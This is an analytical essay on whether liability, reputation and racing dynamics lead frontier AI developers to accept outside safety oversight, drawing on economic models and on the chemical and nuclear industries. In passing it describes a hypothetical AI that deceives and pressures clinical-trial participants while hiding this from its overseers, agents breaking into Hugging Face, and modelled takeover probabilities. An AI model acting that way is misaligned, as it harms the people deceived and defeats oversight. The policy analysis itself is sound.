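Even without a safe harbor, a developer can't pay more in damages than it owns. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) describes a person with $30,000 who could cause an accident that does $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it could cost only $30,000. Similarly, a power company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

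In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, and the chance of an accident, *P*(*x*), falls as it spends more. If the accident would do harm *H*, the best choice for society minimizes *x* + *P*(*x*) × *H*. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. If the company is risk-neutral and its assets, *A*, are smaller than the harm, it will minimize *x* + *P*(*x*) × *A* instead, and so spend too little on care.

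The problem is milder under a *negligence* rule, where a company that took proper care owes nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that proper care costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 3 percent to 1 percent. The care is worth taking because it prevents $2 billion of expected harm. But a company worth $40 billion can't lose more than that, so under strict liability the care saves it only 2 percent of $40 billion, or $800 million, and it doesn't take the care. Under negligence, the company takes the care because doing so removes the whole 3 percent risk of liability, which saves it $1.2 billion, more than the care costs.

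Ball's full safe harbor has much the same advantage. A developer that meets the standard escapes misuse claims entirely, so even a company that couldn't pay for a whole disaster may find certification worthwhile. But if the company in the example were worth $30 billion, carelessness would have an expected cost of only $900 million, and the company would skip the care under either rule.

How much this matters for AI depends on the size of the developer and of the disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the study. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay, and that many smaller startups probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were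 harder to judge because their ability to pay depended on whether their investors would put in more money after such a loss. Both companies' revenues have grown several times over since then, so they should now find it easier to survive a $20 billion judgment. But they still couldn't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and Alphabet probably couldn't either.

### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil addresses the same problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, so ordinary damages can't adequately deter developers from risking them. He proposes making developers pay *punitive damages*, which courts award on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been much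 worse. Developers would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug harms 100 people, who each receive $100,000 in compensation, or $10 million in all. If the jury also decided that deploying this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, and each victim would receive another $20 million.

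A developer could probably still pay $2 billion, and the case might well come before any transformation, so the proposal answers Leicht's worry more directly than ordinary liability does. But it faces large legal obstacles. US courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. Here the multiple would be 200. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change both rules, though he would prefer legislation so that developers know the rules in advance.

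The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. If it chose 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would rise to $20 billion. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some such estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. That is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but the award is still hard to predict, and a developer deciding whether to join a scheme needs some idea of what it would otherwise owe.

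A more serious problem is that there may be few near misses, or that developers may learn to prevent them without preventing catastrophes. Weil accepts both possibilities, and in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* he agreed that companies could have strong incentives to eliminate the warning signs while doing little about the underlying danger. He would therefore base the award heavily on how much reducing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk, though it is hard to see how a court would measure that.

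The damages Weil proposes would make developers more careful, but they wouldn't by themselves lead anyone to join Ball's scheme. The deception in the clinical trial is a fault in the AI system, not misuse by a customer, so the shield wouldn't cover it. Weil and Ball also want to move the law in nearly opposite directions. Weil was still proposing strict liability and punitive damages in a talk that Harvard College (2026) announced for February, along with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

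A legislature could combine the two ideas by exempting certified developers from punitive damages. Suppose the transformative developer in the table saw a 20 percent chance of a $2 billion punitive award, and an 80 percent chance that any award would come early enough to matter. The exemption would be worth $320 million to the developer, far less than the $3.95 billion by which the costs of joining exceed the benefits. It might persuade a developer that was already close to joining.

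### How well the objection holds up

Success would give a developer more to lose in a lawsuit. A company that had taken over much of the world's office work would probably own more than $99 billion, the level at which the transformative developer in the table would join. But damages can't exceed the harm, so those assets give the developer a reason to join only if it thinks misuse of its system could cause harm on that scale. It also has to believe a court could take the money, which a company that much of the economy depends on might doubt.

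The argument from gradual deployment seems stronger to me. Leicht's worry applies most simply to a single decisive release, but developers may transform the economy through a long series of models, each sold while courts still work. Ball's certificate covers a company rather than a model, so a developer that opted out to hurry one system would lose protection for all the others. In the example, the shield saves $475 million in expected damages on each ordinary product. A developer with nine such products, facing separate claims that reach court before the transformation, would join despite the $5 billion delay. The argument's weakness is that the developer could stay in the scheme for years and leave just before the release it cared about most. Its exit would be harder to time if nobody could tell in advance which release was decisive.

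Courts may well keep working after transformative AI is deployed. A company that sells AI to most of the economy needs someone to enforce its contracts, so it has a reason to want working courts even if it dislikes being sued. But a developer that wrongly expected courts to stop working would still stay out of private oversight.

Some evidence suggests that developers still take liability seriously. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reported that Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told a House committee in September 2026 that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and shouldn't get one. He may have overstated what they wanted, because the waiver in Amodei's plan for slowing AI was for "certain kinds of safety conversations". But OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, and a company that expected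 courts to stop mattering soon would have little reason to do that. This evidence is fairly weak, since supporting a bill takes little effort and OpenAI has many current products to protect. If developers won a general exemption, they would have much less reason to seek certification.

Insurance could solve part of the timing problem, because a company pays its premiums before anything goes wrong. The insurer sets the price using its own forecast of whether courts will still be working, so a developer wouldn't pay less just because it believes they won't be. But the companies Leicht worries about may not buy much insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, if a person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go toward losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures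 of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

A law could make insurance compulsory, but a full safe harbor would undermine that insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns lawmakers not to displace liability insurance with blanket immunity for certified companies. Ball's shield is narrower, but it has a similar effect on the claims it covers. A certified developer has no reason to insure against misuse claims that nobody can bring, so no insurer would check how well it prevents misuse.

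## Reputation, repeated dealings and the lessons of other industries

A developer that breaks a safety promise can lose customers, researchers and government contracts, as well as being punished by courts and insurers. It may lose more in later business than it gained by cheating, and this can keep it honest even where no law or contract applies. But the threat works only on a company that expects later business, so a belief that transformative AI is imminent could weaken the deterrent effect of reputation as well as liability.

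### When keeping a promise pays

In the earlier example, two developers accept oversight every year until one refuses, after which both refuse forever. Each gets a payoff *R* (the reward) in a year when both accept, and *P* (the punishment) in a year when both refuse. A developer that refuses while the other accepts gets *T* (the temptation) for that year. The weight *w* is how much a payoff next year counts compared with the same payoff now.

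A developer that always accepts gets *R* every year, which is worth

*R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *w*)

A developer that refuses now gets *T* once and *P* in every later year, which is worth

*T* + *wP* / (1 − *w*)

Accepting is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) and rearranging gives

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the weight must be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 50 percent. That is why the developer accepted oversight at 90 percent and refused it at 40 percent.

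The same condition applies when customers punish the developer. *T* is then the profit in a year when a developer secretly skips tests it promised to run, *R* is its profit in an honest year, and *P* is its profit once customers have stopped trusting it. But customers can only punish a breach they find out about. If outsiders would notice only one breach in ten, the later loss of 18 at a weight of 0.9 shrinks to an expected 1.8. That is less than the gain of 2, so cheating is profitable even for a patient company.

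### If the present market might end

Now suppose the developer thinks there is a chance *m* each year that the present market ends, and that its past conduct won't affect its profits afterward. If *d* is the ordinary discount, the weight on next year becomes

*w* = *d* × (1 − *m*)

The table uses the same payoffs and an ordinary discount of 0.9. The developer accepts as long as the later losses exceed the first-year gain of 2.

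| Yearly chance that the market ends | Weight on next year | Later losses from refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 18.0 | Accepts |
| 10% | 0.81 | 8.5 | Accepts |
| 20% | 0.72 | 5.1 | Accepts |
| 40% | 0.54 | 2.3 | Accepts |
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.6 | Refuses |

Cooperation fails when a developer believes the yearly chance of the present market ending is above about 44 percent. At 44 percent, the market has roughly even odds of lasting another 14 months. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project would imply a chance close to this if a superhuman AI researcher ended the present market as soon as it arrived. It probably wouldn't, because companies would still have to turn its discoveries into products and sell them.

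Even a lower probability that repeated dealings will end makes a developer easier to tempt. If the developer expects no end, a single year's gain would have to exceed 18 to make refusing worthwhile. If the chance of an end is 20 percent each year, a gain of 6 is enough. As with Ball's certificate, a developer might behave well for years and then break its promises for one unusually valuable model.

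The calculation is too pessimistic if people still care after the transformation whether the developer kept its word. The developer in the last row, which sees a 50 percent chance each year that the market ends, would accept oversight after all if it expected to lose just 0.05 a year after the transformation for having broken a promise, compared with 2 a year before. Such a small loss is enough partly because the developer was already close to accepting, and partly because the loss would continue forever. For a one-time gain of 20, the later loss would have to be about 2.2 a year, slightly more than in the ordinary market.

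Governments are the most likely to punish a dishonest developer. They will presumably still control land, power supplies and armies, and a company that runs much of the economy will need their permission for many things and have more business to lose than it does today. Staff have less leverage, since a company whose AI outperforms its human researchers could let them resign. Customers could still punish a dishonest developer if they had another supplier of similar quality, which is more likely if several companies reach transformative AI at about the same time.

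### Known and unknown last rounds

A known end date is worse for cooperation than an uncertain one. Suppose both developers know that 2028 is the last year their conduct matters. Nothing they do in 2028 can affect later business, so both refuse oversight that year. Both can foresee this, so accepting oversight in 2027 earns no goodwill in 2028, and they refuse in 2027 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. When the end date is uncertain, this reasoning has no starting point, because another year might always follow.

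Laboratory experiments support the distinction. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) reports an experiment in which anonymous pairs played prisoner's dilemmas for money. People cooperated 9 percent of the time when they played a single round, and 38 percent when each round had a three-quarters chance of leading to another. Other pairs played a fixed number of rounds, equal to the average length of the games with an uncertain end. They cooperated less than the pairs in those games from the first round, and by the last round they cooperated about as little as people who played only once.

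Dal Bó also tested the condition derived above, using two sets of payoffs and a 0.5 chance of another round. In theory, cooperation could last under the set that required a weight of 0.45, but not under the one that required 0.54. Both players cooperated in almost 19 percent of outcomes under the first set and less than 3 percent under the second. Meeting the condition made mutual cooperation more common, but most outcomes still fell short of it.

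People seem to respond more to the prospect of future dealings as they gain experience. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. For one set of payoffs, its estimates imply that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 percent increases cooperation in the opening round from 49 to 62 percent in people's first game. By their fifteenth game, the increase is from 20 to 81 percent. Developers will probably go through the arrival of transformative AI only once, so the first-game results may be the better guide, though a company with billions of dollars at stake will think harder than someone playing for cents.

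No developer can know years in advance when a breakthrough will come, but each sees its own unreleased models before anyone else does. It might therefore learn that it has reached the last ordinary round of dealings while its customers and auditors still expect many more.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to protect its reputation through a program with almost no penalties. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In October 1989, the US trade association responded with Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The program covered more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000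 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

That year King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared companies inside and outside the program. They used the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the emissions expected for its size and line of business.

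Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and between 1990 and 1996 members improved more slowly than nonmembers. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test was weak because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them appear to pollute more. King and Lenox's study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' progress on pollution, and weak evidence that it slowed that progress.

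Yet the program seems to have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied share prices after 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an accident at one company lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care the loss was about 1.1 percent, and afterward it was negligible. Barnett and King also tested whether the losses shrank because memories of Bhopal faded, and found that the time since the disaster didn't predict them.

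Together, the two studies show that companies can protect a shared reputation by changing public opinion without changing the underlying danger much. If a weak oversight scheme reassured the public about AI, a developer would have less to fear from its rivals' failures and less reason to demand that they improve.

Later research on accidents is more favorable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. A different method put the figure at only 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The program may have worked better on accidents because an explosion damages a company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms other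 people.

The industry later added the outside checks that critics had asked for. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the program replied that it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and introduced a security program with third-party verification. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report said his work with Lenox had helped the program achieve its promise.

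Certification became mandatory in 2005, but the results have been disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no clear effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. An outside certificate may add little if the standard is easy to meet or failing has few consequences.

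### The nuclear operators' institute

The nuclear industry went much further after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and shares what it learns among them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over 100 interviews to describe how the institute changed the industry. The title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who said that each company with a nuclear license was "a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident at any plant would affect them all.

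The institute relies heavily on peer pressure. It confronts chief executives with their plants' results in front of one another, and Claims Journal (2010) quoted one nuclear official as saying, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, the institute persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems. It did this with a board made up entirely of nuclear executives, which suggests that an industry-run body can be strict when its members have enough to lose.

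The institute also had the government behind it. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees, who called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Insurers add some pressure, since the institute's rating of a plant affects its owner's premiums. But Thomas points out that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, and that neither insurance nor direct regulation had prevented Three Mile Island.

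Safety also saves the utilities money directly. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an institute executive's estimate that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. It also cites a 1998 MIT study, which found that the institute's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

It is harder to say how much of the safety record is due to the institute. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so, unlike in the chemical industry, there are no non-members to compare them with. The regulator's chair told Camacho that the institute's inspections were far more intrusive than the government's, but he was defending a plan to reduce government inspections. Ellis, who once ran the institute, was more cautious, and wrote in slides for a talk that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient".

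### How far AI resembles either industry

Wolak and Taylor compare nuclear power with finance. They credit the institute with part of the nuclear industry's success but warn that some methods cannot or should not be transferred from one industry to another. AI resembles nuclear power in some ways that matter for reputation and differs in others.

There are few frontier AI developers, so they can watch one another more easily than companies in a large industry can, and each bears a larger share of any damage to their common reputation. Ellis counted 26 members of the nuclear institute, and Thomas expects an equivalent body for AI to have perhaps a dozen. By April 2026 every major frontier developer except xAI, Elon Musk's company, belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. King and Lenox found that larger and better-known chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, and frontier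 developers are very well known. But unlike US nuclear utilities, US AI developers compete with foreign companies for many of the same customers, and a US body couldn't bind those companies.

It is less clear that an accident at one AI company hurts the others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a worried customer could have moved to Anthropic or Google. Utilities usually can't gain customers from another utility's accident. Still, direct rivals don't always benefit. Barnett and King cite earlier research finding that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company issuing the recall. An AI disaster large enough to bring emergency laws would probably hurt every developer, but the smaller incidents that come first may not teach developers that they depend on one another's safety.

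Bad conduct is also harder to detect in AI. A nuclear plant stays in one place for decades, and the institute monitors its operating data continuously and sends inspectors. King and Lenox could do their study only because US chemical plants had to report their emissions, and they thought similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier developers can use a model internally for months before the public knows it exists, and they can limit what assessors see or publish. In the earlier example, a company that expected outsiders to catch only one breach in ten would cheat even if no transformation were coming.

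The sanctions available in AI are closer to those of early Responsible Care than to those of nuclear power. Thomas notes that the Frontier Model Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government supervision. It couldn't simply start fining its members, because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can punish one another. The Illinois audit law gives private oversight some public backing, but a state's power to require an audit is much weaker than a federal regulator's power to shut down a reactor. Legislators could strengthen the sanctions for AI, so the gap is a weakness of present arrangements more than of the analogy with nuclear power.

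The nuclear analogy fails most clearly on how much a firm can gain by getting ahead. Rees thought the nuclear institute benefited from government regulation that reduced competition between utilities. A utility that skimped on safety might save some money, but it couldn't use the savings to take over the electricity market. A frontier developer might think that a few months' lead will decide who controls the most valuable technology in history. In the model's terms, *T* is far larger in AI, and the developer may also believe that few years remain in which it would face the consequences of cheating.

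Nuclear power now has ambitious newcomers too. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined the institute's supplier program. President Trump wanted the pilot reactors to sustain a nuclear reaction by July 4. A former official of the regulator told Camacho that newcomers hadn't seen the institute's benefits and were more likely to regard it as red tape.

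Some of this reluctance may be temporary. Oklo hoped to join within the year, Deep Fission and Last Energy indicated that they might join, and an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully. The institute's methods, built around large conventional plants, may also suit small reactors poorly. But an accident at any plant could ruin the startups along with the utilities, and that shared risk had not yet persuaded most of the startups to join. Most have no running reactors to protect. Frontier AI developers already have large businesses, so they should behave more like the utilities, unless they come to see those businesses as small compared with what the next model could bring.

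## How competition rewards speed over safety

A developer's loss from waiting for an outside check depends heavily on whether its rivals have to wait too. The mathematical models below, which describe races between AI developers, leave out private auditors, but they help show how much a developer loses from a delay and how much of that loss comes from competition.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

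*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

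A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *E*, where *E* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *E* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *E* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams and nobody knows how capable any of them is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *E*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets *E* more than it would from a rival's success. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

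*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *E*)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster more likely. A higher *μ* makes it less likely, because differences in capability then matter more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas when *μ* is 2, meaning that the largest possible capability gap between two teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

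| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how capable the teams are makes this race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead over the runner-up, so the danger is greater when the race is close.

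Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 6, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

The finding about knowledge could count against private oversight, since auditors who publish what they learn may show developers how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that the slightest lead wins the race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) assume instead that a small lead only improves the odds of winning. In their model, competitors compete less when they discover they are far apart and cut more corners when they discover they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge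 only when small leads usually decide the race. Teams in these models also choose their safety level once and can't respond to what they see later. Developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, and secrecy makes restraint harder.

All the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* want to avoid a disaster, but they still take large risks. A developer that fears catastrophe might therefore still resist a delay, at least when its rivals don't have to accept one.

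### Racing toward an expected loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts the industry toward speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

They also find that above a critical number of companies, the race continues even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI carries a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost every company $100 billion. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains $50 billion and the others gain nothing. The winner would lose $10 billion on average, so each company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a company that lets a rival win would lose $40 billion on average, because the catastrophe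 would hurt it anyway, so it does better by racing.

Competitive pressure could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to develop it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026) that companies may support regulation because shared constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. If he is right, a developer could sincerely want audits for all developers but refuse to be the only one audited.

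In this model, limiting resources such as computing power doesn't always reduce the danger. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of companies. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because each company can do more safety work alongside its development. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

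### What a month's lead is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the losses from a delay. Gan models three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent, and each developer chooses a share for capability research that stays constant throughout the takeoff period. A larger capability share shortens the period, but less than proportionally. Halving that share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the period only from 18 months to about 22, because total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do.

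The danger at any moment depends on how capable the models are, how fast they are improving and how much safety knowledge has accumulated. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the chance of getting through without a catastrophe is *e*^(−*H*). Slowing down lowers *H* because developers know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but it also raises *H* because they spend more time at that level. With Gan's baseline numbers, the first effect is larger, so slowing down reduces *H* overall.

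A developer's payoff is

*e*^(−*H*) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *q* × *Z*)

The first term is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. *T* is the number of months until the developer completes its takeoff, and *r* is its monthly discount rate. *B* is what the developer will be worth without the prize for commercial leadership, *Z* is the prize, and *q* is the developer's chance of winning it. A catastrophe at any developer eliminates every developer's payoff.

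The contest for the prize depends on arrival dates:

*q* = *e*^(−*kT*) / (the sum of *e*^(−*kT*) over all developers, each with its own *T*)

Here *k* measures how much arriving early improves a developer's odds. Gan sets it at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. In a race among three developers, one that is a year ahead of both rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. The contest is fairly mild, since a company that arrives late can still win.

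Suppose *N* developers are level and one of them considers taking a month longer. Discounting costs it *r*, or 0.25 percent of its expected payoff. The delay also lowers its chance of the prize by *k* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by the developer's expected stake, *B* + *Z*/*N*, gives a further proportional loss of

*k*(*N* − 1)*p* / *N*

where *p* is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, *Z* / (*Z* + *NB*). Gan assumes that the prize is half of that value. With three developers, the loss is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 / 3, or 2.5 percent. The month therefore costs the developer 2.75 percent of its expected payoff in all.

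In return the world becomes a little safer. Let *V* be the amount by which the cumulative hazard would fall if every developer took a month longer. If only one does, the hazard falls by *V*/*N*, because each developer is responsible for an equal part of it. The developer accepts the delay if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p* / *N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

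*V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

For three developers, the hurdle is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. When the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a cut in hazard of that size lowers that chance by about two percentage points. If a common rule set the same research share for all three to maximize their combined payoff, one of them would still win the prize at any pace. Delay would then reduce their combined payoff only through discounting, and all of the reduced hazard would count. The hurdle would fall to *r*, or 0.25 percent. The developers would all gain from many joint delays that each would refuse to make alone.

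*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that a larger catastrophe does nothing to deter racing. In its model, the risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. The risk doesn't cancel in Gan's model, because a developer that speeds up makes a catastrophe more likely and takes into account a third of the danger it adds.

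The racing hurdle rises with the number of developers. With the other inputs unchanged, it is 5.0 percent for two developers, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. Gan assumes here that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds to the hazard, research shares can fall as the industry grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

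### How much faster the race goes

The model's most important inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal that gives some concrete numbers "for the sake of example". In that example, three companies going at full speed finish the takeoff in a year and a half, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A system of outside risk assessments and government limits cuts the chance to about 40 percent. Gan fits the model to these figures and describes the result as an illustration, so it is not a forecast.

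| Version of the race | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
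| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Even 0.06 percent of computing power is a large amount by the end, so the common rule is less like a pause than it looks. If computing power doubles every six months for 69 months, it grows about 2,900-fold. The model assumes this growth even in versions where better AI models arrive years later and investors might be less willing to pay for it. A common rule that delays the end by no more than a year is easier to imagine, but it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

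The model can't show that real developers race because of the prize. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then chose the value of *k* that would make them do so. At that pace, a month of joint delay would cut the hazard by 8.3 percent. Discounting and the shared hazard account for only 0.75 percentage points of that, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5. If the borrowed figures are right, ordinary impatience wouldn't produce a race this fast, even combined with indifference to the danger rivals bear.

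In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when developers race and 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest, so that the prize no longer depends on speed, lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent and closes 91 percent of the gap. The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest depends on what else is in the model when Gan removes it.

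Gan also tries the opposite order, first making each developer count all the danger its own research adds, while it still competes for the prize. The hurdle is then 2.75 percent, developers put 3.1 percent of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent. Removing the contest next lowers that chance to 6 percent, which closes only 39 percent of the original gap.

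The two answers differ because the causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates acts as if every private benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. With the contest, this raises 2.75 percent to 8.25 percent, whereas without it there is only the 0.25 percent from discounting to triple. No order of considering the causes is the correct one, so the 91 percent figure shouldn't be quoted alone. The two answers average 65 percent.

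The results also depend on the borrowed 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. When Gan lowers it to 25 percent, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent. The contest then explains 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first, 20 percent if second and 44 percent on average. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are lower still, at 5 to 10 percent. Below about 12 percent, developers in the model would put more than half their computing power into research even with no prize for speed, because a month of delay would add so little safety. Competition is therefore a less important reason for developers with such low estimates to dislike waiting.

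The fit also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of *k* then makes half of computing power the equilibrium choice. When Gan keeps *k* at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff to 12 months or less, developers race as fast as they can. This matters for Leicht's worry, which includes developers that expect a very sudden breakthrough.

### Safety requirements without a speed limit

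The closest thing to an audit that Gan tests is a rule requiring every developer to put a given share of its computing power into safety research. Each developer remains free to choose how much of the rest goes to research.

| Required safety share | Capability research share when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
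| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

When developers spend five times as much on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls by 21 percentage points. This is a large improvement but far smaller than the common rule achieves, partly because the developers respond by racing faster. Once they know more about safety, another month of delay removes less risk, but the reward for arriving early is unchanged, so each developer shifts more of its computing power to capability research.

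In the last row, developers shift everything away from customers, giving 25 percent to safety and 75 percent to capability research. No real company could do this for long, but developers in the model can because customer revenue doesn't count toward their payoff. A developer that needed sales to pay for chips would have less room to speed up, so Gan probably overstates this shift.

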